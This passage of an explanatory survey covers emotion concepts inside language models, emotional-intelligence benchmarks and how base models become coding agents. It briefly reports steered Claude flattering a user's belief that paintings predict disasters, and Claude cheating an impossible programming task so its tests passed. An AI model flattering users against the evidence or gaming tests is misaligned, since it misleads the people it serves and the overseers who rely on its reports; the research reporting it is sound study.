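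In conversation, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and subtracting them made it harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude's normal reply was politely sceptical, but with the "loving" vector added, it suggested that the user might be painting with "extraordinary intuition".

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects functional emotions, meaning expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of an emotional human and driven by internal emotion concepts.

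### What post-training changed in Claude

The team also applied the vectors to Claude's base model and compared its activations just before the assistant's reply with those of the post-trained model. The two models' emotional profiles were similar, correlating at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" more active, and "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The changes were nearly the same on both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), so post-training seems to have altered Claude's general tone more than it taught it a special response to distress.

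In one prompt, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because the model understood them better. The base model wrote that it was "honored by your trust" before expressing concern about isolation. The post-trained model's reply was much more direct. It began with the concern and described the isolation as a warning sign.

The base model's preferences among the 64 activities were also close to the finished model's, except that preferences for harmful activities were weaker in the finished model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the vectors come from pretraining and that post-training shapes how they activate.

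This comparison has two weaknesses. First, it used the same vectors for both models, which is valid only if each direction means the same thing before and after post-training. Second, the base model's training text presumably included writing about AI assistants, or conversations with them, since it described itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic" in reply to a question about being withdrawn from service. Some of what it shares with the finished model may therefore come from that text and not from descriptions of people.

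### Base and tuned Gemma models

To find out whether post-training changes the directions themselves, researchers have to extract them separately from each model. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated Anthropic's procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found the valence axis again, with a correlation of 0.72.

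*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extends the test to six models. It covers three sizes of Gemma 2, each as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions. These are the correlations with human ratings:

| Model | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
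| Gemma 2 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

All three base models already have this structure, so post-training did not supply the emotion concepts. Hollowell predicted that tuning would strengthen both correlations, and decided in advance to count only changes of at least 0.15. Averaged over the three model sizes, the valence correlation rose by 0.056 and the arousal correlation fell by 0.083. A later analysis suggested that the threshold was too strict and that these shifts are real, so tuning does change the structure, but only slightly.

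An organised set of emotion concepts is one ingredient of emotional responsiveness, and these models acquired it through prediction alone. That favours the view that emotional AI doesn't need a separate breakthrough, at least for this ingredient, though responding well to someone who is upset takes much more.

Part of the structure also exists before the model's first layer runs, in the word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the embeddings alone, and they correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51. For arousal, the correlation was at most 0.18, so the layers contribute most of that axis. Models learn their embeddings in pretraining too, so this result doesn't place the origin of the concepts at a later stage. But it weakens the idea that the geometry shows a model working out what characters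 feel, because some of it may show only that sad stories contain sad words. In a related test, a simple comparison of word counts matched emotions between two separate sets of story topics about 88% of the time.

The study is also limited because Claude wrote all the stories, so the results describe how Gemma represents emotions as Claude portrays them in fiction. The six models tested all belong to the Gemma family, and Google trained the two smaller sizes partly to imitate a larger model. Hollowell didn't steer the models or measure their behaviour, so the study can't show whether these directions affect what Gemma writes.

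Evidence from other model families supports the main finding but makes the effect of tuning less clear. Zhang and Zhong trained classifiers to read emotions from the activations of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. On the pretrained models, the classifiers were 69% to 76% accurate across seven categories, compared with about 14% by chance. On the same plain text, tuning raised accuracy slightly for the Qwen models and lowered it slightly for the Llama models.

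*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a larger effect. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning roughly doubled a measure of how neatly activations group by emotion, from 0.044 to 0.091. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the score was higher in the base model (0.089) than in the tuned one (0.038). The paper concludes that tuning teaches Llama to organise emotional information it could already detect. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) finds a valence axis in two more models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. In Gemma the axis is strong in the early layers and collapses later, while in Apertus it first appears around the middle layers. These results show that the axis is common, but not which stage of training produced it, because both models were instruction-tuned.

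### Distress-like output in Gemma

Models that start from similar bases can still behave very differently. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models questions and impossible puzzles, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher more than 70% of the time. Google's Gemini models also showed raised frustration, but every model from another developer scored that high less than 1% of the time. Some of Gemma's replies were coherent apologies for failing, and others broke down into capital letters and repeated symbols.

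To find which training stage was responsible, the researchers compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo. Base models don't reliably answer chat messages, so the team gave all six models the same partial replies to continue. They took 20 frustrated replies from Gemma and cut them off where the emotional language began. They also made a second, shorter version of the ten replies about puzzles, cut after 20 tokens, while the tone was still neutral. Claude then paraphrased the openings so they wouldn't favour Gemma's style, and each model continued each opening 50 times.

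The base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration. On the openings about ordinary text questions, 14% of the Olmo base model's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training reduced frustration in Qwen and Olmo but increased it in Gemma. From neutral openings, 6% of the tuned Gemma model's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the tuned Qwen and Olmo models.

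The gap between 6% and 2% is only about 20 replies out of 500, all from ten openings, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Gemma also showed more frustration after tuning in the other settings. Olmo is the clearest case, because its base model was the most prone to frustration on text questions, while its tuned version showed very little. A base model's emotional tendencies therefore don't determine those of the assistant that developers build from it.

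Changing that temperament took little training. Soligo and colleagues paired 280 frustrated answers to number puzzles with calm answers to the same puzzles, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles. A measure of emotion inside the model also fell, which suggests that the training changed more than the model's wording. Scores in mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

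Training the model to imitate 650 calm answers did not work. Even the successful version did not remove the behaviour completely. When the team had the model continue from deep inside a very frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. One would expect this if pretraining provides a wide range of emotional behaviour and post-training makes some of it more likely. The researchers had no access to Google's training data, so they could not identify what had amplified the distress.

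### Why the results do not show feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not show subjective experience. Steering may be weaker evidence of experience than it appears. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model uses emotion concepts to predict text, so changing one of them will change the text whether or not the model feels anything. The paper calls instead for evidence of internal states that track the system's own history and that human emotion concepts in the training data can't fully explain.

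Claude's "desperate" vector meets the first half of that standard. On an impossible programming task, it became more active as Claude's attempts failed and less active once a cheating solution passed the tests. But a human programmer in the same position might well be desperate, so a model that had only learned to predict human programmers would show the same pattern.

The vectors also differ from human emotions in how long they last and whose emotions they represent. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. The team trained a separate classifier to look for a lasting emotional state, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.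 This result doesn't rule out such a state. A language model can look back at earlier text, so it could maintain a consistent mood without storing one, and Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that persistence is a fair test for this kind of system.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even the term "functional emotions". Emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, but the paper finds that Claude's representations adjust its output without comparable reorganisation. This is a good reason to use the word "emotion" carefully, but it doesn't refute the measured effects of these representations on Claude's choices and behaviour.

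## How well emotional skill holds up in tests and conversation

Language models outscore most people on written tests of emotional intelligence. They perform less consistently in conversation, and the models best at naming emotions often don't write the best replies. The emotion concepts they learn in pretraining are a starting point for emotional responsiveness, but researchers disagree about what else it requires.

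### Written tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence with tests whose questions have right and wrong answers, much as they measure reasoning. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

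The researchers' summary for general readers, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, describes a typical question in which Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels afraid. The test-taker has to pick the most likely cause: forgotten office keys, the sound of laughter, a barking dog behind a fence, or footsteps in a dark alley (the correct answer).

Some people would be more afraid of the dog, so the question is about what frightens people in general. Experts chose the right answers for one of the tests, and the designers of the others relied largely on theories of emotion or conflict. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what psychologists would expect. Some people may have scored lower because they disagreed with the psychologists.

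The models might also have memorised the answers, but this probably explains little of their lead over people. Anyone can download the questions for three of the tests, and the models led by 18 to 26 points on those. They led by more, 30 points, on a test of emotion regulation whose questions are under copyright.

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, and 467 people took both versions. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones, but the gap was much larger on some tests. Scores rose from 69% to 93% on one and fell from 68% to 47% on another. ChatGPT could write sensible questions about emotion, but it couldn't reliably match the difficulty of the originals.

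Even a perfect score on a multiple-choice test would leave much of emotional responsiveness untested. Each question presents an emotional moment already picked out and described, with a list of possible answers. In a conversation, a model has to notice the emotion without being asked, work out what the person wants, write a reply and change its approach if the reply goes badly.

### Tests based on conversation

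Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models with FACET, a set of 480 items in both Chinese and English. Some items have fixed answers. For example, a model has to choose the right emotion from a list of 62, or rate how serious a crisis is. Other items call for a reply to someone who is upset, and comparisons between pairs of replies give each model an Elo score. These are the English results:

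| Model | Fixed-answer items correct | Hidden emotions correct | Conversation Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 38.3% | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 33.3% | 1,079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 30.8% | 1,080 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 30.6% | 1,089 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 23.3% | 1,263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 1,164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 24.7% | 1,150 |
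| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 24.2% | 891 |

Kimi K2 wrote the best replies despite ranking sixth on the fixed-answer items, while GPT-5 ranked second on those items but eighth in conversation. The rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.3 in both languages, but with nine models that is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

Hidden emotions were hard for every model. In one item, Mary discovers that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend, and she offers to leave the two of them alone. Her words are accommodating, but the correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. The scoring is strict, so a model got no credit for answering "grievance" where the experts had put "dissatisfaction".

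Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional skills do not improve uniformly as models become larger or more intelligent. But their nine models came from nine developers and differed in much more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots, without knowing which ones. For each turn, they recorded their emotions, what the chatbot had done and what they would have preferred, and they compared three versions of its reply. Eleven models then read the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers.

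The models' rankings on different skills were largely independent. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, with 64.6% correct, where chance is 50%. But it came last on yes-or-no questions about how participants wanted the chatbot to behave, with 76.7%, while Mistral Large came first with 82.7%. All 11 models were worse at tracking the emotions of participants who had a mental health diagnosis, which is worrying if those people are more likely to seek support from a chatbot.

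These rankings are based on only 11 participants and might differ in another group. The task is also hard for people. Three annotators who tried to predict the participants' preferences in seven of the conversations scored between 50% and 72%, so the best models were within the human range.

*HEART* (2026) compares replies written by 12 people and 16 models for the next turn in 300 emotional support dialogues. Raters who didn't know who had written each reply preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. In 20 dialogues where the person seeking help was angry or resistant, the best models only matched the average human. People more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat their reassurance.

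Unlike FACET, *HEART* found that emotional skill tends to rise with general ability. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with an index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's o3, which had the same score on the index, were 117 Elo points apart in emotional support. Hippocratic AI, which builds voice agents for healthcare, led the study, and its model came second.

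### Tests, training or a missing mechanism?

Part of the unevenness comes from the tests. HEART ranks GPT-5 first, 59 Elo points above Kimi K2, while FACET's English results put it 314 points below Kimi K2. The detailed scores agree more closely. In HEART, GPT-5 did best at responding to the details of the situation and worst at sounding like a thoughtful person. In FACET, it came second in English at helping users cope and last at sounding natural. Both studies therefore suggest that GPT-5 gives useful help in a stiff style, but they differ in how much style counts.

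Scores can also change when the model and the test stay the same. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) repeated identical simulated crisis conversations five times, and even the most consistent model's score on one measure of crisis handling ranged from 2 to 10. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* found that the score of an older model, GPT-3.5, on a written emotion test also depended on the prompting strategy.

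The best evidence that training explains much of the gap comes from an experiment that changed only the training. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play an upset user and, after each reply, update its ratings of the user's negative emotion and willingness to engage, both from 0 to 100. A final score of 0 means the user ended up no better or worse than at the start, +100 means a realistic good outcome, and −100 means a breakdown.

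All 15 models tested scored below zero when the user pressured them to give up a necessary boundary. Some refused rigidly, and others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the complaint. The same models mostly did well at comforting people, a task closer to the warm, helpful style that ordinary post-training encourages.

The team then trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with RL on 2,009 other scenarios. A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped, so they also rewarded each reply for its immediate effect:

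r = ½ · (−Δa / 100) + ½ · (Δt / 100)

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 10 points and raises willingness to engage by 6 receives a reward of 0.08. The training program subtracts the conversation's average reward of this kind from each reply's reward, so these rewards shift credit between replies without changing the rating of the whole conversation.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from −22.4 to +22.4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored +3.4 before training, so in this family quadrupling the size helped, but less than training did. After training, the larger model scored +28.7, higher than any commercial model in the study. Its coding and science scores barely changed, while its mathematics score fell from 73.3% to 69.6%.

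This favours the view that the foundation is sufficient, because a modest extension of a known method greatly improved the skill without a new kind of model. The extension mattered, however, since the smaller model reached only −4.9 with just the reward at the end. Even the full method raised its score for handling pressure only to +0.2, meaning the simulated user felt about the same at the end as at the start. The gains carried over to a different simulator and two other benchmarks, but in all of them an AI system played the user or judged the replies.

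Newer models were not always reliably better than older ones. In AttuneBench, GPT-5.4 tended to rank replies in the opposite order from the participants, while the newer GPT-5.5 did not. But Claude Opus 4.7 was not reliably better than Opus 4.6 at predicting preferences. GPT-5.5 was also the only model in the top group both for judging individual turns and for understanding whole conversations, so one model can do both well. These studies all predate GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the strongest current models still have the same weaknesses.

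### Affective computing and the other senses

In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that computers need to recognise emotions to interact well with people. She treated emotion as an engineering problem of its own, and researchers in the field she founded built dedicated systems to read faces, voices and bodily signals. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* contrasts this approach with the possibility that emotional competence emerges in a large general model.

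In 2001, Picard and two colleagues published an experiment in which a volunteer tried to feel each of eight emotional states every day for several weeks. Sensors measured muscle tension, pulse, skin conductance and breathing, and a program identified the state 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. But readings of different emotions on the same day were more alike than readings of the same emotion on different days, so the team had to correct for the day.

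This approach predicts that a text-trained model can't detect an emotion that someone shows but doesn't write down. If a person types "I'm fine" while crying, the model receives only the words. The prediction is clearly right, but the limit is in the model's input, and developers can add other inputs without replacing the model.

In their survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to give a language model a recording. An encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and an adapter converts these into the form the model uses for tokens. The model then writes its answer. They report that such systems perform competitively with specialised ones and can handle a wider range of tasks.

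In 2023, Alibaba tested Qwen-Audio, a general audio-language model, on lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. It identified 55.7% of the emotions correctly, compared with 54.2% for WavLM-Large, a dedicated speech model. Neither result is impressive, because always answering "neutral" would be correct about 48% of the time.

Emotion-LLaMA, which Zebang Cheng and colleagues built in 2024, adds sound and video input to an open language model. On film clips from a dataset it hadn't trained on, it picked the right emotion from seven options 59% of the time. When each emotion counted equally, its accuracy was only 46%, so it was much worse at some emotions than others. On a benchmark closer to its training data, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed emotions with false alarms.

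These results suggest that dedicated sensing can be added to a generative base, but they don't show that the combined system responds well. *EmoS* (2026) tests whether speech models can recognise emotion in the voice, follow how a speaker's emotions change and identify what caused them. In *FACES* (2026), which adds visual context to emotional support conversations, no system was best on every measure. The specialised system gave the most varied replies, while Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored highest on one measure of how closely replies matched the reference replies in meaning.

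Bodily signals are the hardest to add because there is so little data. Wu and colleagues list a collection of 151,654 emotional speech clips from podcasts, while a well-known set of brain and body recordings has 1,280 trials from 32 people. Disagreement between human annotators is another obstacle. Only 25.9% of the candidate pictures for one image collection met its requirement that a majority of annotators agree on the emotion.

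### Emotion as the regulation of a body

Several theories imply that sensors would not be enough for emotion, because emotion is partly how an organism manages its own body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that bodily reactions help a person make decisions by marking some options as dangerous before the person can explain why. He studied patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, who had normal intelligence but made disastrous life choices.

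Damasio's team tested the idea with a gambling game. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid well but caused even larger losses over time. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such response and kept choosing the bad decks. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned this interpretation because healthy players, when asked in more detail, often knew early in the game which decks were better.

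If Damasio is right, a text-trained model should be able to describe emotional situations but lack the signals that guide a person's choices when reasoning alone is too slow or uncertain. Claude's emotion vectors complicate this prediction because they influence its choices, even though they don't monitor or regulate a body.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, gives language a larger role. In her theory, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need, such as more energy or a faster heartbeat. It then uses concepts learned from other people to interpret the resulting sensations as anger, fear or excitement. On this theory, a text-trained model could learn the concepts and explain anger well, but it could never be angry because it would have no bodily sensations to interpret.

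Barrett's work also casts doubt on systems built to read emotions from faces. In a 2019 review, she and her colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are not, such as when concentrating. Facial images therefore can't replace context, which language models are comparatively good at using.

Jaak Panksepp, who studied animals, traced emotion to older circuits beneath the cortex. Young rats still play after surgeons remove their cortex, which suggests that at least one kind of emotional behaviour doesn't depend on sophisticated concepts. His theory predicts that a model trained on text would lack the basic drives that make an animal seek, fear or play, however many descriptions of them its training data contained.

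### Responding to emotion without having it

These theories mainly concern whether a system can have emotions, and much less whether it can respond to them suitably. One of Damasio's patients shows how much the two can differ. In 1991, Damasio and Jeffrey Saver reported that a man whose frontal damage had wrecked his social life still performed normally on tests of social knowledge. A written test could not detect what he had lost, so a model's 81% is no evidence that it has emotions.

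Lacking a body doesn't show that a model's support is poor. A doctor can relieve a patient's pain without feeling it. Support works if it helps the person who receives it, and most current tests don't measure that. HEART's raters judged how empathic a reply sounded, but the paper notes that a slightly awkward reply that names a hard truth might do more good. HEART recommends following people over time to see which kinds of support improve their well-being.

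## How a text predictor is turned into an agent

A language model predicts the next token, while an agent chooses actions to achieve a goal. A program can turn a predictor into an agent by carrying out whatever action the model predicts a capable person would take. Base models can already complete some programming tasks this way. But predicting what a capable person would do is a different problem from acting well, and better prediction alone doesn't completely eliminate the difference.

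### Why a good predictor can act badly

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

When the model sees the expert open a box, it predicts a prize and is always right. When it has to choose a box itself, it can only pick at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty because the opened box always held one in the recordings. It treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is.

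The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which statisticians write as do(a). Choosing a box at random reveals nothing about the hidden arrangement θ, so the chance of a prize stays at one half:

P(prize | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½

The mistake does more harm over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model that didn't know which machine was best imitated an expert who usually played it. When the model counted its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it tended to repeat them, and it settled on a bad machine in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

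Chatbots can make the same mistake with their own output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing. People who name a paper's author in writing usually know who it is, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

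As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model while it acts. The model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then says what they would have done. The training program penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the episode continues from the model's own choice. The expert must be available throughout training. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same result from recordings alone.

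Douglas and colleagues identify another gap, which appears even when no information is hidden. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses. If the training data come from people who play at random, two thirds of the winning games start with a heart, because few players who start with a diamond happen to play two more. A model that predicts the moves in winning games will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time. Its first move is based on how the random players would have continued, even though the model itself would always follow a diamond with two more and win.

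Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on the best possible strategy in simple finite games, provided the first model gives every action some probability. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

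The same paper tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches, five of which had a new secret setting in every game. The model had learned from experts who knew the code, so it was far too confident that the lock would open once it had set those five. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The retrained model opened the lock 17.1% of the time, about as often as before (16.3%), because it still had no way of knowing the code. A model that had learned only from random play opened it 0.05% of the time. The model therefore got nearly all of its skill from the expert recordings, and retraining corrected its expectations about its own actions.

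Even a perfect predictor has both gaps, so neither comes from a model being too small or having too little data. This is evidence against the idea that scaling up prediction is enough by itself, but not against the wider claim that scale and known training methods are enough, because reinforcement learning essentially teaches a model from its own successful attempts. However, these experiments used toy games, so they don't show how many of a large language model's mistakes come from these gaps.

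### The agent loop

Most language agents work in a loop. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) writes one run of an agent as a sequence of actions and observations:

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

Suppose the goal is to fix a bug. The text given to the model starts with a description of the bug, and the model writes a command to search for the relevant file. The scaffold, the program around the model, runs the command and adds the output to the text. The model reads the output and writes another command, perhaps to edit the file or run a test. If the test fails, the model can revise its edit. The run ends when the model issues a command to finish or reaches a step limit.

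Observations also reduce the problem that Ortega and colleagues describe, and make it negligible when they reveal the hidden facts. An agent that guesses the wrong cause of a bug will often see a test fail, but a chatbot may never receive a correction when it guesses the wrong author.

The scaffold lets the model act but doesn't train it. Mid-training on trajectories, which are records of agents at work, familiarizes the model with the loop. Demonstrations then train it to imitate good runs from start to finish, in the finished product's format. The model learns from the consequences of its own actions mainly during RL. Whether RL also creates new abilities is disputed.

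### What base models can do in the loop

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they tend to give an ordinary scaffold malformed commands. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by treating the agent's work as a document to continue. Their method, ASAP, gives a base model a log in which each step contains written thinking, a command and the command's output. The model continues the log, and the scaffold runs each command the model writes.

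The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in public software projects. The team ran six open base models eight times on each task, using two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. With SWE-agent, the best model was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which solved 37.7% of the tasks on an average attempt. With OpenHands, the best was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, at 39.2%. The lowest scores were 7.1% and 4.0%, respectively.

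The models could solve many more tasks than they could solve reliably. Using SWE-agent, MiMo solved 59.4% of the 500 tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but only 16.4% in all eight. An older Qwen model solved 24.2% at least once and none every time.

ASAP helps the models by starting each log with three steps written by a post-trained model, which may already have opened a relevant file. The team checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution, and stopped at three because longer openings sometimes did. On a sample of 100 tasks, MiMo solved 42% with three opening steps, 32% with one and 28% with none. Qwen3.5-35B solved 33%, 27.7% and 24%. The opening steps therefore raise the scores substantially, but the models keep most of their ability without them.

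The scaffold also gives a model one short hint if it tries to submit its work without editing any code, and one if it keeps repeating a command. If the model makes the same mistake again, the run ends. The hints contain no code, but knowing when to stop and when to try something else is part of agency, so the scores somewhat overstate what the base models can do alone.

The format of the log mattered even more than the opening. Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 33% to 4.3% when the team wrote the whole log in JSON, a rigid data format. A base model can therefore score low on an agent test because it can't handle the format, even if it could do the task.

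The tasks come from public projects, so some of the solutions may have been in the models' pretraining data. Qin and colleagues checked for a different kind of cheating and found that models appeared to search the internet for a solution in only 0.07% of runs.

### When the ability appears during training

A base model's training data may already include agent trajectories, which are records of agents' actions. Qin and colleagues trained their own 30-billion-parameter model, so they could examine the effect of these records by testing checkpoints. The first two training stages contained no agent trajectories, although the second included questions, answers and instructions. After the second stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were valid, but it solved only 10.15% of the tasks.

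The third stage added trajectories, and the score rose to 27.30%. The model became much more likely to edit code without help and to test its changes. The share of runs that produced a usable code change rose from 36% to 64%.

But the third stage also increased the length of text the model trained on, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. An agent's log can exceed 8,000 tokens, so the earlier checkpoint may have failed partly because it couldn't use the whole log properly. The team had to stretch its context with a mathematical adjustment to test it. Two further stages extended the context to 256,000 tokens and continued the training on trajectories, but raised the score only to 30.65%. This suggests that extending the context beyond 32,000 tokens added little, but the result doesn't show how much of the earlier jump came from the trajectories.

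An experiment at NVIDIA separates the two changes better. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model 100 billion tokens of mid-training with a 256,000-token context. Only one copy's data included agent trajectories. After identical training on demonstrations, the copy with trajectories solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and the copy without them solved 60.5%. A model that had skipped mid-training solved 59.7%. The trajectories therefore helped more than the longer context and the other data did. The gaps might have been wider before the demonstrations, which gave all three models extensive practice as agents.

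### A published mid-training recipe

Agent trajectories make up only 10% of the training tokens in the NVIDIA team's full recipe. About 41% of the tokens describe problems in software projects and the code changes that fixed them. Another 20% come from whole code repositories, and 20% repeat pretraining data to preserve general skills. The rest is long documents, histories of code changes, and logs from building and testing software.

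The team compared models with and without this mid-training after the same 100 billion tokens of demonstrations. These are the percentages of tasks solved on one attempt:

| Model and benchmark | No mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (500 billion tokens) | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.5 |
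| Nemotron 3.5 Super (280 billion tokens) | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE | 11.7 | 15.7 |

The gains are useful but modest, and the larger model, Super, got slightly worse on two of the four tests. Each comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. They also didn't test whether the same number of extra tokens would have helped as much in pretraining or in the demonstration stage. Lightning solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified without mid-training, so mid-training improves the process but isn't required for agency.

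Mid-training helped most in unfamiliar scaffolds. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, it raised Lightning's average across six scaffolds from 48.1% to 59.8%, although the gain in OpenHands was only 3.8 points. A model that works in only one scaffold may have learned that scaffold's conventions more than how to pursue a goal, so the improvement across scaffolds is some evidence that the training taught a more general skill. The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, but the team didn't test whether that variety caused the improvement.

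The team trained the model to predict the actions in the trajectories but not the tool outputs. A model trained on both scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% for the model trained only on actions. Singhal and colleagues suggest that long, noisy outputs such as test logs take up capacity that the model could use to learn actions. Other groups train on tool outputs, hoping that the model will learn how its environment reacts, so the result may depend on the details of the training.

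These experiments show that a model can learn a good deal of agency through prediction if its training text includes records of agents at work. They leave open whether ordinary human writing would be enough. Much of the trajectory data came from earlier AI models that had presumably been post-trained themselves, so a base model that learns from it is partly copying skills that other kinds of training helped to produce.

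### What post-training changes

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Tested its changes | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Revised its edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
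| Formally submitted its work | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Produced no change to the code | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

The base models already searched, edited and tested, but they were much worse at recovering from a failed test and at finishing. This kind of persistence is close to the core of agency, so post-training changes more than format.

The comparison isn't controlled, because the post-trained models used the ordinary scaffold, without the three opening steps, while the base models used ASAP. The opening steps should have favoured the base models, so the true difference may be larger, but the change of format makes this hard to judge.

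### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small improvements in reliability have a large effect on long tasks, just as they did on the ten-token answers in the debate about sudden abilities. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

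H = ln(s) / ln(p)

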